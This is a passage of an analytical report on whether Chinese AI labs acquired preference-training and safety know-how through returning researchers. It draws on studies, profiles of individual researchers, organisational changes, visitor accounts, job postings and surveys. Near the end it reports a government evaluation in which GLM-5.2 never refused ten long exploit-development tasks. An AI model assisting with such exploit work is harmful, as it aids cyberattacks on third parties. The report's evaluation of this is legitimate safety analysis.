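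The same calculation for 2019, when Sheehan and Zhuang estimated that 37% of Chinese graduates were at Chinese institutions, gives about nine returnees per 100. Over six years, the total in China rose by more than 30 per 100, while the number of returnees rose by about two. This estimate is rough because it combines two datasets and assumes that everyone who studied in China stayed. Still, it suggests that the growth came overwhelmingly from people who never left for graduate school.

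The Financial Times has reported a headhunter's count of more than 30 moves in a year. It can't give a rate of return because it doesn't include the people who stayed. A headhunter is also most likely to know about senior people whom companies are competing to hire. But 30 such people could make a large difference to a handful of Chinese laboratories without showing up in a study of 100 conference authors.

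A few returnees can matter a lot. Of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten, two founded companies (one of them Moonshot), two took senior positions at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. If a laboratory needs only one person who has run preference training, the number of researchers who stayed in America is not very informative.

### What a returnee adds

*China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026), from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarises the largest recent study of how returnees affect the people around them. The study, a working paper by the economists Shihang Ru, Heiwai Tang, Bernard Yeung and Xinbei Zhou, uses more than 600,000 papers published between 2003 and 2022 in highly selective journals of chemistry, physics, the life sciences and general science. The economists identified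 probable Chinese ethnicity from names and counted scientists as returnees when their affiliation moved from another country to China. The annual number of returnees rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022.

The economists first looked at Chinese scientists who worked directly with a returnee. These scientists might benefit simply from having an international partner, so the economists studied those who already had co-authors outside China, and followed them from before their first paper with a returnee to several years afterwards. They measured quality by citations, adjusted for the number of co-authors and compared with other scientists who published in the same year. This measure rose by about 8% in the year of the first joint paper and was about 15% higher three years later.

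This design removes one rival explanation, but returnees may also choose collaborators whose work is already improving, so some of the 15% could have happened anyway. The economists got similar results with several statistical methods, which supports their finding, but none of these methods involved assigning returnees to collaborators at random.

At a typical institution, one additional returnee was associated with a gain of about 17% in citation-based research quality among scientists who had never written a paper with a returnee or with anyone outside China.

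Working near a returnee is associated with a bigger gain than working with one, which seems odd. Part of the reason may be that scientists with no foreign partners start from a lower level. A rise from 10 to 11.7 is 17%, while a larger rise, from 20 to 23, is only 15%. The institution may also be changing. Suppose a university opens a well-equipped laboratory and hires three returnees and 20 strong local scientists. The average quality of its local scientists will rise even if the returnees never speak to them. The economists allowed for how strong each institution already was, but an improving institution could still produce this pattern.

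The 17% is therefore an association, and it does not imply that five returnees would add 85%. The gains were concentrated in chemistry and physics, and were weak or absent in the life sciences and in general science journals. The study did not cover computer science.

Most comparable research looks at how well returnees themselves do rather than what they change. A 2023 study in *Science* found that young scientists recruited by a Chinese government programme went on to publish more than similar scientists who stayed overseas, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). *Talent hat, cross-border mobility, and career development in China* (2024) also found that returnees with this kind of funding published more than their peers and had more impact, but warned that publication records may not capture a researcher's ability. Talented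 people are more likely to go abroad in the first place, as *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of Chinese Science System* (2019) points out, so returnees would probably do well even if they had learned nothing overseas.

Two other studies suggest that neither a foreign degree nor a permanent return is essential. Tian's *Brain circulation, diaspora and scientific progress* found that the growth in China's research output came mainly from returnees with Chinese degrees, not foreign ones. They had trained at home and then spent time abroad, perhaps in a research post. A count of foreign postgraduate degrees, like the Economist's, would miss them.

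In *The Contribution of Chinese Diaspora Researchers to Global Science*, Xie and Freeman (2020) studied Chinese researchers who stayed abroad. They found that papers from China were more likely to cite a foreign paper if one of its authors belonged to the Chinese diaspora, and concluded that these researchers helped China catch up in science between 2000 and 2015 without moving back. Li Mu's video lectures and Yao Fu's essay on GPT-3.5 reached Chinese engineers in much the same way.

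This research offers little evidence about engineers in companies. VoxChina's *Returnees and Innovation* notes that most studies of highly skilled returnees have looked at academics and entrepreneurs. An engineer who keeps a training run from collapsing may improve the model without publishing a paper, so a study based on citations would miss the benefit.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education (*Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, 2026) that "what moves with the researcher is tacit knowledge", such as knowing which research questions are most useful. This is plausible for preference training too, given how much Zhipu had to work out for itself about running PPO at scale. The economists' results fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that returnees know how to get papers into elite journals. An AI company would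 value those two kinds of knowledge very differently.

### Who worked on post-training

None of these sources records which researchers worked on alignment. A DeepSeek author who speeds up the company's chips counts the same as one who trains its reward models, and a NeurIPS author may work on an unrelated subject such as medical imaging or robotics.

A better count of returnees would start with the people who did a model's post-training, separating safety work from reasoning where possible. It would trace their careers through CVs and personal pages, using names in Chinese characters, because automatic matching makes too many mistakes for a group this small. It would also need dates and job descriptions, because someone who built reward models at Google in 2022 could have brought back valuable experience that someone who studied computer vision in Texas in 2014 probably couldn't. It would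 then compare these people with those who did the same company's pretraining. If returnees were much more common in post-training, that would suggest the company needed foreign experience for that work in particular.

DeepSeek's R1 paper is a good source for a rough picture of where the company's post-training researchers studied. DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, so nearly everything new in it is post-training. The paper lists 194 contributors, 18 of them as core. College Towns searched for the education of those 18 and found at least part of it for 12. All 12 had studied in China, if a doctorate in Hong Kong counts.

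At least six of these 12 nevertheless have foreign affiliations in the OpenAlex data that Zegart and Johnston used:

| Core contributor | Education that College Towns found | Foreign affiliation in OpenAlex |
|---|---|---|
| Daya Guo | Sun Yat-sen University, jointly with Microsoft Research Asia | Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Microsoft Research (UK) |
| Junxiao Song | Zhejiang University, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | South Korea |
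| Peiyi Wang | Tianjin University, Peking University | Boston College |
| Qihao Zhu | Peking University | Carnegie Mellon University, Singapore |
| Ruoyu Zhang | Peking University | Started in the United States |
| Zhihong Shao | Beihang University, Tsinghua University | University of Michigan |

Both columns could be right in some cases, since Chinese doctoral students often spend a few months at a foreign university. College Towns found that another R1 contributor had visited Stanford this way. Other entries look like errors. Guo's British affiliation, for example, is probably the database's label for Microsoft Research Asia. At least half of these 12 people would count as international based on their OpenAlex records, but none would based on their degrees.

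The core contributors could also have learned from teachers who had been abroad, though College Towns found only one foreign doctorate, from Tokyo, among six academics at Peking and Tsinghua universities who had advised or worked with members of DeepSeek's team. Like Guo, others on the team had worked with researchers at Microsoft Research Asia.

At least 12 of the 18 core contributors therefore seem to have trained in China, and it is unknown where the other six trained. This is good evidence about the people who developed R1's reasoning, but much weaker evidence about those who worked on its safety, because the core contributors may have had little to do with R1's refusals. DeepSeek trained a separate reward model for harmlessness, and any of the 194 people listed on the paper could have built it.

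## Founders and research leaders who returned

A few people have returned from American companies to jobs where they help decide how a large Chinese developer trains its models. Someone who worked on preference or safety training abroad, then joined a language-model developer that did not yet use it, would be a strong candidate for having brought the method.

None of the best-known returnees fits that description:

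| Researcher | Move | Preference or safety work abroad | Company's earlier use of preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang Zhilin | Founded Moonshot, 2023 | No sign of it | None, as the company was new |
| Pan Zizheng | Nvidia to DeepSeek, 2023 | No sign of it | Unclear, first documented in January 2024 |
| Wu Yonghui | Google DeepMind to ByteDance, February 2025 | Senior role on Gemini, own part unclear | Documented by 2024 |
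| Yao Shunyu | OpenAI to Tencent, December 2025 | Mainly AI agents | Documented by November 2024 |
| Zhou Hao | Google DeepMind to Alibaba, January 2026 | Factual accuracy, reportedly reinforcement learning | Documented by September 2023 |
| Jiang Xu | OpenAI, then founded Light Origins, 2024 | InstructGPT | None, as it is a robotics start-up |

### Yang Zhilin and Pan Zizheng

Yang earned his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, and did research at Google Brain and Meta. Sheehan and Zhuang write that he returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot, but he had probably been back for some time by then. He co-founded a Beijing start-up, Recurrent AI, while still a student, and finished his doctorate in 2019. The 2022 conference version of the paper that introduced GLM, the model line behind Zhipu's ChatGLM, lists Tsinghua as one of his affiliations.

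When Yang left the United States affects what he could have learned there. Someone who worked in an American laboratory until 2023 might have heard from colleagues how OpenAI and Google were training their chatbots. If Yang left around 2019 or 2020, he left before OpenAI wrote the InstructGPT paper. His best-known work from his American years, Transformer-XL and XLNet, was on pretraining and did not use human preferences. Transformer-XL let a model carry information from one stretch of text to the next, and XLNet trained a model to predict words in many different orders.

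Yang seems to have brought one research interest with him. Moonshot promoted its first Kimi assistant mainly for reading very long documents, the problem Transformer-XL had addressed. The InstructGPT paper had been public for a year when Moonshot started, so Yang's team could use it as a starting point for preference training.

Pan became a symbol of the returning researcher when DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American chart. In 2023 he had chosen to join DeepSeek rather than stay at Nvidia, according to The Business Times, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison asked publicly why he had taken his talents to China. DeepSeek published its first DPO results in January 2024, so the dates don't rule him out as a source of the method, but his field makes it unlikely. His doctoral work at Monash University in Australia was on making image models more efficient. His choice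 is better evidence that DeepSeek could compete with Nvidia for a good engineer than that it needed foreign help with alignment.

### Wu Yonghui at ByteDance

Wu studied at Nanjing University and the University of California, Riverside, and spent 17 years at Google, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. He worked on search ranking, moved to Google Brain, and in 2023 became a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, where he helped develop Gemini. ByteDance hired him in February 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 had overtaken Doubao in daily users almost overnight, according to Exame's *Na China sem ChatGPT e Claude* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

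Wu had met one of the central problems of preference training by 2016, when he was lead author on the paper about Google's neural translation system. His team tried to improve the system with reinforcement learning, using an automatic measure of how closely its output matched human translations. The translations scored higher, but human judges didn't find them any better. Fudan's researchers later saw the same failure with PPO. Wu would also have known how Google organised the preference training of Gemini, although public sources don't show what he personally contributed to it.

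ByteDance had worked on RLHF before he joined. Three of its employees co-wrote Fudan's study of PPO in July 2023, and the company described its own RLHF framework in 2024.

The best-documented changes under Wu are to the organisation of Seed. From October 2025, Zhu Wenjia, who ran its work on applications, reported to Wu instead of ByteDance's chief executive, according to TMTPost's *字节Seed大重组*. In August 2026, the foundation-model team created four new departments, as TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) reported, and a fifth followed in October:

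| Department | Head | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrain Data | Li Chenggang | Data for all kinds of model |
| Horizon RL | Tang Shengyu | Reinforcement learning to raise general ability |
| Product Posttrain-Work | Qin Yujia | Agents and office products |
| Product Posttrain-Chat | Zhu Wenjia | Consumer chatbots |
| Model-Alignment & Preparedness | Yan Lin | Safety and alignment |

TMTPost's commentary mixes leaked emails and press reports with its own interpretation. It credits Wu with bringing a rigorous management style from Google DeepMind. That may be true, but any company whose model team had grown to about 2,000 people would probably have had to divide up the work more clearly.

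The fifth department is the clearest change to safety work under any of these returnees. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*, it will write rules for how models should behave, train and test models against them, and monitor risks, including models helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chinese media call Seed the first frontier laboratory in the country to give this work its own department. The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports that Seed promised the team computing capacity comparable to that of its frontier-model teams.

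Yan reports directly to Wu, so Wu must at least have accepted the plan. There is less reason to think Wu brought it with him. The department opened 20 months after he arrived. Yan was already in charge of calibrating the Doubao models, and the staff came from Seed's existing Responsible AI team and part of its chat team. "Preparedness" is OpenAI's term for work on severe risks, and ByteDance could have taken it from OpenAI's published framework.

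Some of the pressure seems to have come from above him. In August, ByteDance reportedly set up a separate department for AI data and safety at the same level as Seed (TechNode, *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department*, 2026). The company's founder, Zhang Yiming, who built his career in China, had reportedly told Seed in July that it would not rely on distillation to improve its models (TechNode, *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation*, 2026).

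### Yao Shunyu at Tencent

Two well-known AI researchers share the romanized name Yao Shunyu. Tencent's chief scientist writes his given name 顺雨. The other, who writes his 顺宇, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025.

Tencent's Yao studied at Tsinghua and earned his doctorate at Princeton, where he worked on language agents, which are models that take actions as well as write answers. His ReAct method has a model alternate between reasoning and acting, so it can use the result of a search to decide what to do next. VietTimes' *Rời OpenAI về Trung Quốc ở tuổi 27* reports that he joined OpenAI in August 2024 and led development of the agent behind Operator, a product that controls a web browser for the user. OpenAI trained Operator to ask for confirmation before important actions, so Yao probably saw some safety training firsthand, though it wasn't his main subject.

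Tencent was already doing preference training. Its report on Hunyuan-Large, published in November 2024, describes using DPO both on comparisons prepared in advance and on new answers that a reward model ranked during training. Yao joined 13 months later. (The Standard's *Former OpenAI technical researcher Tian Yonglong joins Tencent's LLM team* says he left OpenAI in September 2025, which is compatible with a December appointment.)

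Yao arrived around the time of a large reorganisation at Tencent. In December 2025, the company created units for AI infrastructure, AI data and data computing, and put him in charge of both AI infrastructure and large language models. He reports to Tencent's president, which is unusual for a technical leader at a big Chinese technology company, according to CIW's *Tencent’s AI gamble runs through WeChat*. In March 2026, Tencent closed its AI Lab, a research unit nearly ten years old. In July, it merged the teams for language models and for models that handle images, sound and video, and put Yao in charge of the combined department, according to the Vietnamese news site VietTimes.

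Tencent's leaders made these decisions, and how much Yao influenced them isn't public. The merger gave him more authority, but the closure of the AI Lab fits a wider shift from open-ended research to products, a shift the company might have made without him.

In a June 2026 conversation, published in machine translation by Sinica Podcast as *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey*, Yao called pretraining and post-training together "a universal hammer that can strike any nail". He said the methods had matured and it had become harder to find good problems to use them on. He said he had joined Tencent largely because its many products gave it many such problems. He was speaking at a Tencent event for business customers, so he had a reason to praise the products. Still, his comments suggest that his main value to Tencent was not knowledge of a secret training method.

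The results since he arrived are harder to credit to him. Hunyuan 3.0, Tencent's first major release after hiring him, came out in April 2026, according to The Standard's *China's Tencent releases new open-source AI model for coding, research tasks*. In a blind test by 270 Tencent experts, it scored 2.67, against 2.51 for Zhipu's GLM 5.1, as HK01's *騰訊再從OpenAI挖角 傳姚順雨前同事田永龍已加盟 參與VLM研發* reports. But Tencent was also spending far more, with capital expenditure of 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, nearly all of it for AI computing and models, according to CIW. A better model four months after he arrived could be due as much to the chips, or to work his predecessors had begun, as to him. The reported changes at Tencent concern infrastructure, data and products, and none created a safety team like ByteDance's.

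Yao may have made it easier for Tencent to hire others. Tian Yonglong, who had worked with him at OpenAI, joined in mid-2026 to develop models that combine vision and language. Tencent has also had trouble keeping staff. Pang Tianyu, who co-wrote the Singapore paper that found the biases in GRPO, joined the Hunyuan team from Sea AI Lab in February 2026, and Chinese media reported in late November that he had left. He knew a lot about reinforcement learning for language models, but he had learned it in Beijing and Singapore, and his team had already published its main findings on GRPO.

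### Zhou Hao and the changes at Qwen

Among returnees who joined language-model developers, Zhou's foreign experience is the closest to preference training, though accounts of it differ. The Business Times calls him a former head of reinforcement learning for Gemini. TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026) notes that Google's report on Gemini 1.0 lists him as a co-lead of work on factual accuracy in Gemini's applications. The contributor list in Google's report is the firmer evidence, but he could have held both roles at different times, since he also worked on later versions. Work on factual accuracy is also part of post-training, because a developer has to teach a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer.

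Zhou joined Alibaba in January 2026, 28 months after the company's first Qwen report described a working PPO system. By then Alibaba had also used DPO, GRPO and guard models. Zhou therefore couldn't have introduced preference training to Qwen, though he could have improved it.

The people who ran Qwen before him had mostly built their careers in China. Lin Junyang studied at Peking University, joined Alibaba in 2019 and became Qwen's technical lead in 2023, according to ZDNet Korea's *알리바바 AI '큐원' 프로젝트 리더 하차…AI 경쟁 속 리더 공백 우려*. Yu Bowen, who headed post-training, earned his doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zhou Jingren, the executive who oversaw Qwen from the beginning, had returned from Microsoft, where he worked on systems for storing and processing data. But he joined Alibaba in 2015, two years before Christiano and colleagues published their paper on learning from human preferences.

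Most of this leadership left or changed jobs in 2026:

| Date | Change at Alibaba |
|---|---|
| January | Zhou Hao joins, and Hui Binyuan, who worked on coding models, leaves |
| 4 March | Lin announces that he is stepping down, and Yu reportedly resigns the same day |
| March | Chief executive Eddie Wu sets up a task force on foundation models |
| 8 June | Alibaba merges its model teams into a division under Wu, and makes Zhou Jingren chief scientist |
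| 13 June | Media report that Zhou Jingren has asked to resign |
| September | Alibaba appoints Liu Dayiheng as head of Qwen's language models |
| 27 November | Alibaba denies that Zhou Hao has left |

Some entries are less certain than others. Lin announced his own departure, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba’s Qwen AI division head becomes latest exec to leave this year*, but the report about Yu came from the Chinese outlet LatePost. The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him* lists Hui among those who followed Lin, although Hui had already left in January. Alibaba had not responded to the report about Zhou Jingren when TMTPost covered it. Two employees told The Information about Liu's promotion (*Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*). Alibaba disputes the story about Zhou Hao, saying the publisher made up his departure and got a character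 in his name wrong.

Liu, who was in charge of Alibaba's Qwen language models at the end of the year, earned his doctorate at Sichuan University. A returnee was in charge of the models' post-training.

Zhou Hao may not be responsible for Qwen4-Max's safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks, although he was overseeing post-training when the model came out in November 2026 and Google DeepMind had tested Gemini for such dangers. ByteDance also turned to weapons risks that autumn, and more capable models gave every developer more reason to worry about them. Part of the cyber protection came from filtering the training data, which is not normally the job of a post-training team.

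At Zhipu, the first author of the ChatGLM paper, Zhenyu Hou, was still a doctoral student at Tsinghua.

### The InstructGPT author who chose robots

Jiang Xu has experience the other returnees lack: he worked at OpenAI from 2019 to 2023 and is listed third on the InstructGPT paper. 智东西's *前OpenAI算法专家入局具身模型，融资数亿，招商局投了* (2026) says his research there included RLHF. He then moved to China and founded Light Origins in Shenzhen in late 2024.

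His company, Light Origins, makes models for robots. In August 2026, it published a paper on controlling a robot's movements and showed a humanoid 90 centimetres tall. Segye Ilbo quotes Jiang as saying that China's strengths are supply chains and hardware, and a robotics company can use both. By the time he founded the company, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek had all published accounts of their preference training. If he had joined Moonshot in 2023, he would have been the obvious explanation for any RLHF it did. He may have advised friends at other companies, but there is no public evidence that he did.

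Wu Yi, another former OpenAI researcher, came closer to bringing useful experience back to China. He joined Tsinghua in 2020, and his group published a detailed comparison of PPO and DPO in 2024. He left for Meta in April 2026.

### What experience could still add

Even if none of these returnees introduced preference training, they could know things that would improve it. Laboratories rarely publish their failed experiments, and papers seldom explain how staff decide that a training run has gone wrong and should stop. Similarly, a company may publish its safety test results but not how it settled an argument over whether a model was ready for release. No public account shows any of these returnees passing on such knowledge.

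A rough calculation suggests how much a company could save by knowing which experiments fail. Zhipu's larger PPO run took at least 64 chips for two to three days. Suppose its team had ten ideas for improving the training, and a new colleague knew that seven would fail. Skipping those seven runs, at three days each, would save three weeks and about 32,000 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that is roughly $65,000, probably much less than the colleague's salary. If each run instead took a hypothetical 2,000 chips for two weeks, the same advice would save more than $9 million. This kind of experience could therefore be worth much more to a company training very large models in 2026 than it was to Zhipu in 2024.

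Companies no longer have to look abroad for this expertise. VietTimes reports that specialists from ByteDance have moved to Tencent to build its training infrastructure. Daya Guo, a core contributor to the GRPO paper, left DeepSeek for ByteDance in April 2026 to lead a team working on agents. Tencent and Alibaba had also approached him, according to LatePost, and Alibaba reportedly offered to put him in charge of post-training. If the report is right, Alibaba thought someone who had learned much of this work at DeepSeek could do the job now held by Zhou Hao, who spent years at Google.

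## What researchers, visitors and job advertisements report

CVs don't show how researchers learned to train a reward model or whether they worry about what an AI model might do. No returnee or head of post-training at the Chinese companies appears to have said in an interview where they learned the methods. The best available sources are DeepSeek's founder, a group of foreign visitors and the companies' job advertisements.

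### Liang Wenfeng on experience

Liang Wenfeng was doubtful from the start about hiring from abroad. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, 于 (2023) asked him soon after he founded DeepSeek whether he would recruit from OpenAI or Meta's AI lab. He replied that experienced people suited short-term goals, but that ability, creativity and enthusiasm mattered more in the long run, and that China had plenty of suitable candidates. In his view, an experienced person immediately says how to do something, while a beginner keeps trying until they find a solution that fits the circumstances.

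Liang also expected both large companies and start-ups to have their own language models by the following year, because everyone was working from published papers and code. Reproducing an existing model would take only a few training runs or some fine-tuning, whereas original research needed many more experiments and better staff. His account supports the idea that the basic methods arrived through publications, but he was talking about language models in general, and DeepSeek had not yet released one.

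In a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates, he said that nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas. He described the team as mostly new graduates, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and people a few years out of university. He said that technology has no secrets but that copying it takes time and money. He also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computing as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because weaker model design and training doubled the requirement and data doubled it again. If he was right, Chinese companies had used the published papers to get started but had not learned everything the leaders knew from them.

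Liang's remark about returnees applies to one team rather than the whole company, since Pan Zizheng had chosen DeepSeek over Nvidia the year before. Liang was also arguing that Chinese companies could innovate instead of following, so he had a reason to stress home-grown talent. He said almost nothing about preference training, and came closest when he mentioned research on making models "more human-like".

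### Inside the laboratories

In late April 2026, a group of writers and researchers from the United States and Britain toured the leading Chinese laboratories. Three of them published accounts that help show how people there learn. Nathan Lambert is a post-training lead at the Allen Institute for AI, according to AI Proem's *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, so he was well placed to judge technical conversations. Matthew White works at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, and Kevin Xu writes a newsletter called Interconnected. Their accounts agree on many points, but the three attended many of the same meetings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had visited separately.

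Lambert's *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (Interconnects) reports that a large proportion of the core contributors at all the laboratories are still students. They have to absorb a great deal quickly from published research and the company's own code, and he thinks they do it well because they have few old assumptions to drop. Xu writes in Interconnected (2026) that most of the "interns" he met were doctoral students on placements of one or two years, with the same access to data and computing as permanent staff. Most came from Chinese universities and had not studied abroad. The laboratories told the group that they didn't regard professors or PhD graduates with long industry experience as a good source of talent, because the field was too new and moving too fast.

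Universities support these placements because they don't have enough computing power for their students' ideas. Supervisors lend the students to companies that have enough, and the two sides publish together. The interns who worked on the GRPO paper had much the same arrangement.

In *Eight Days in China*, White asked researchers how they kept up with American work. Nearly all of them named X, the social network, and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. X is blocked in mainland China without special software, but every researcher he spoke to read it daily. Reading X keeps them in closer touch with American researchers than papers alone would. Within hours, an engineer in Hangzhou can follow an argument between two Californians about why a training run failed, without knowing either of them.

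White found that most engineers had learned the systems side of reinforcement learning on the job rather than at university. Xu reports that some laboratories devote three-fifths of their computing to research and a fifth each to pretraining and post-training, so they can test many ideas before committing to a large run. Every laboratory White visited praised DeepSeek's innovations, particularly GRPO, and many had incorporated them. White also calls ByteDance's verl a cornerstone of the Qwen team's training software, which is firmer evidence of use than Alibaba's name on the verl project page.

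White gives returnees a larger role than Xu does. He says most laboratories mix people who did graduate work in the United States or Britain with people who trained in China, and that the returnees do the most to keep the laboratories connected to foreign research, by reading papers as they appear and going to conferences. Xu was describing interns, while White was describing whole laboratories, so both could be right. But the hosts may also have chosen people with good English to meet the visitors, since only about 30% of the visitors spoke Mandarin, according to a reply in the comments on Interconnects. That would make returnees seem more common than they are.

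White also believes that Chinese graduates of American universities are now going home instead of joining American laboratories. But a visitor to Beijing meets only those who went home, and most of the researchers the Carnegie Endowment tracked had stayed in the United States.

The accounts conflict even on working hours and relations between companies, which are easier to observe than how someone learned PPO. White saw about six engineers at their desks on a holiday weekend and called it a myth that Chinese staff outwork Americans by working longer hours. Xu describes people working overtime through a national holiday and probably sleeping on cots in the hallway. Lambert heard only respect between rival companies, but a reader who says they work at one of them replied that the tribalism is real and that people may not have wanted to show it to a visitor.

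### What the job advertisements ask for

Job advertisements can be studied without relying on what a host chooses to show a visitor. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, covers openings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba. Technical posts at these companies required an average of 1.6 years' experience, compared with 5.5 years at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

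Part of this difference arises because the Chinese average counts posts that give no figure, such as those for students, as requiring no experience. Among advertisements that do give a figure, the Chinese average is 3.4 years, which narrows the gap from 3.9 years to 2.1, still a large difference. Nearly a fifth of the Chinese companies' engineering openings were for campus recruitment, and ByteDance runs a programme called Top Seed for students and recent graduates. Companies recruit on campus partly because government authorities press universities to find jobs for their graduates this way.

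The low experience requirements for junior posts suggest that companies don't think they need people who have already trained models in California, but a few returnees could still play an important role, since one experienced person can teach twenty beginners. Companies also approach senior people directly, so appointments like those of Yao Shunyu and Zhou Hao may well not appear in advertisements. Even for junior posts, an advertisement shows what the company wants rather than the background of the person it hires.

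Wu and colleagues sort the companies' work by product area, such as coding, robotics and voice. They don't report what post-training jobs require, how many advertisements ask for overseas experience, or how many concern safety or red-teaming. Somebody could gather these details from the same kind of material, and repeating the exercise each year would show whether companies were looking for more safety staff.

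They also found that Beijing appears in 63% of the advertisements, and researchers told Lambert's group that moving between companies is as normal there as in the United States. A method that one company has mastered can therefore spread quickly to its neighbours. MiniMax also had 16 openings in San Francisco. Some or all may be commercial jobs, but a Chinese company with an office there could employ American-trained researchers who never move to China, and a count of returnees would miss them.

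### Whether concern about risk came too

Some of the people who developed RLHF, including Paul Christiano, saw it partly as preparation for controlling far more capable systems. The method works just as well for people who have never considered that purpose.

Lambert found that far fewer researchers in China than in the United States had developed views on the long-term social risks of AI, or wanted to influence what happened. Those in China saw their job as building the best model, and questions about how models ought to behave, which are central to alignment, seemed to confuse them. He first put this down to extreme humility and a reluctance to comment on subjects they weren't informed about. In a correction to the essay on 7 May, he wrote that humility could still play a part, but that these researchers had also grown up in a system that doesn't encourage debate about how society should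 be organised.

The correction weakens his original observation a little, because someone with no opinion and someone who prefers not to share one with a foreigner would give much the same answer. The reader who says they work at one of the laboratories did have an opinion. They wrote that building superintelligence takes people who are "mature enough to take responsibility for intelligence", and that an engineering mindset and power often overwhelm wider perspectives. Nobody can check who wrote this, but they were commenting online rather than speaking in a meeting room with colleagues present. Another commenter blamed narrow university courses, and said that plenty of Chinese scholars debate the ethics and economics of AI but seldom with the engineers.

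The researchers Xu describes agreed that AI should not do bad things, but thought the government could and should prevent it. Xu suspects that they see little point in worrying about policy because they have so few ways to affect it. White found safety researchers at most of the major laboratories and thought their work was genuine. They concentrated on moderating content, complying with regulations and preventing misuse, which is close to what the Chinese standard tests.

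Liang may be less worried than most about the dangers of artificial general intelligence. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, they never came up in a four-hour meeting he held with investors, the minutes of which leaked in July 2026. This is weak evidence of what he thinks in private, because the investors had come to hear about revenue and chips.

### Surveys

Surveys can reach people who would not speak openly to a visitor. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024, and compared the answers with American polls:

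| View | Students at Tsinghua and Peking | US adults, 2022–23 polls |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a six-month pause in developing large AI systems | 35% | 51–61% |
| Government should regulate AI | 85% | 55–82% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 67% |

Only 17% of the students thought AI could pose an extinction-level threat, and they ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, as American adults had in a similar poll. Yet when Corvino and Li asked the students which AI risk concerned them most, existential risk was the second most common first choice, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

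The students' views are at best a rough guide to the engineers' views, because although they attended universities that supply many of the engineers, most were probably not studying AI. They also had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, which may have made some of them cautious, especially when answering the question about government regulation. A 2023 Chinese survey that Corvino and Li cite is more relevant because it covered students and scholars in AI-related fields. About 76% of them thought AI could eventually match or exceed human intelligence, but most didn't expect this before 2050. People who expect it that late have less reason to worry now, however dangerous they think it would be.

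O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 AI researchers around the world in the summer of 2024. Only 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry, and 4% named alignment and control. These figures combine all countries, and about 8% of those who named a country, or roughly 300 people, worked in China. The survey was in English and most respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so it is weak evidence about staff at Chinese companies. However, it provides a broader comparison for the visitors' reports than White's, which set the Chinese laboratories against Anthropic and OpenAI, where talk of existential risk is unusually common. The Chinese engineers may be quite ordinary by the standards of AI researchers generally.

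Concern about catastrophe is easier to find among senior Chinese academics and policy advisers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) writes that the experts behind the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, seem sincerely concerned about catastrophic risks and may be influencing the national leadership. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements of such concern, including a warning that AI could eventually replace humankind and cause its extinction. MIRI is an American group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so it was looking for encouraging examples.

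If these advisers succeed, engineers at Moonshot or Alibaba may test for severe risks because the government or their employer requires it, even if they are no more worried themselves. The visitors came in April 2026, six months before ByteDance opened its safety and alignment department, and might hear different answers there now.

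## How safely the finished models behave

Testing released models is another way to find out what reached the Chinese companies, without relying on anyone's CV or account of their own work. If a company had learned to make its model helpful but not safe, the model would help everyone, including people who want to do harm.

Chinese models are now clearly helpful, but they are much less consistent in behaving safely. The US government tests AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates Zhipu's June 2026 model about level overall with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. These tests measure coding, science and mathematics rather than what people prefer, but a model has to follow instructions to complete a long coding task.

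### Dangerous requests

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose, and it refused most of them. CAISI then gave it ten longer tasks that involved developing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. GLM-5.2 never refused, although each task could run to 300 turns. These tasks were not openly framed as malicious, and security staff do similar work to test their own systems, so the model seems better at recognising bad intentions than dangerous work. Both sets are small, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still accept all ten about once in 18 tries.

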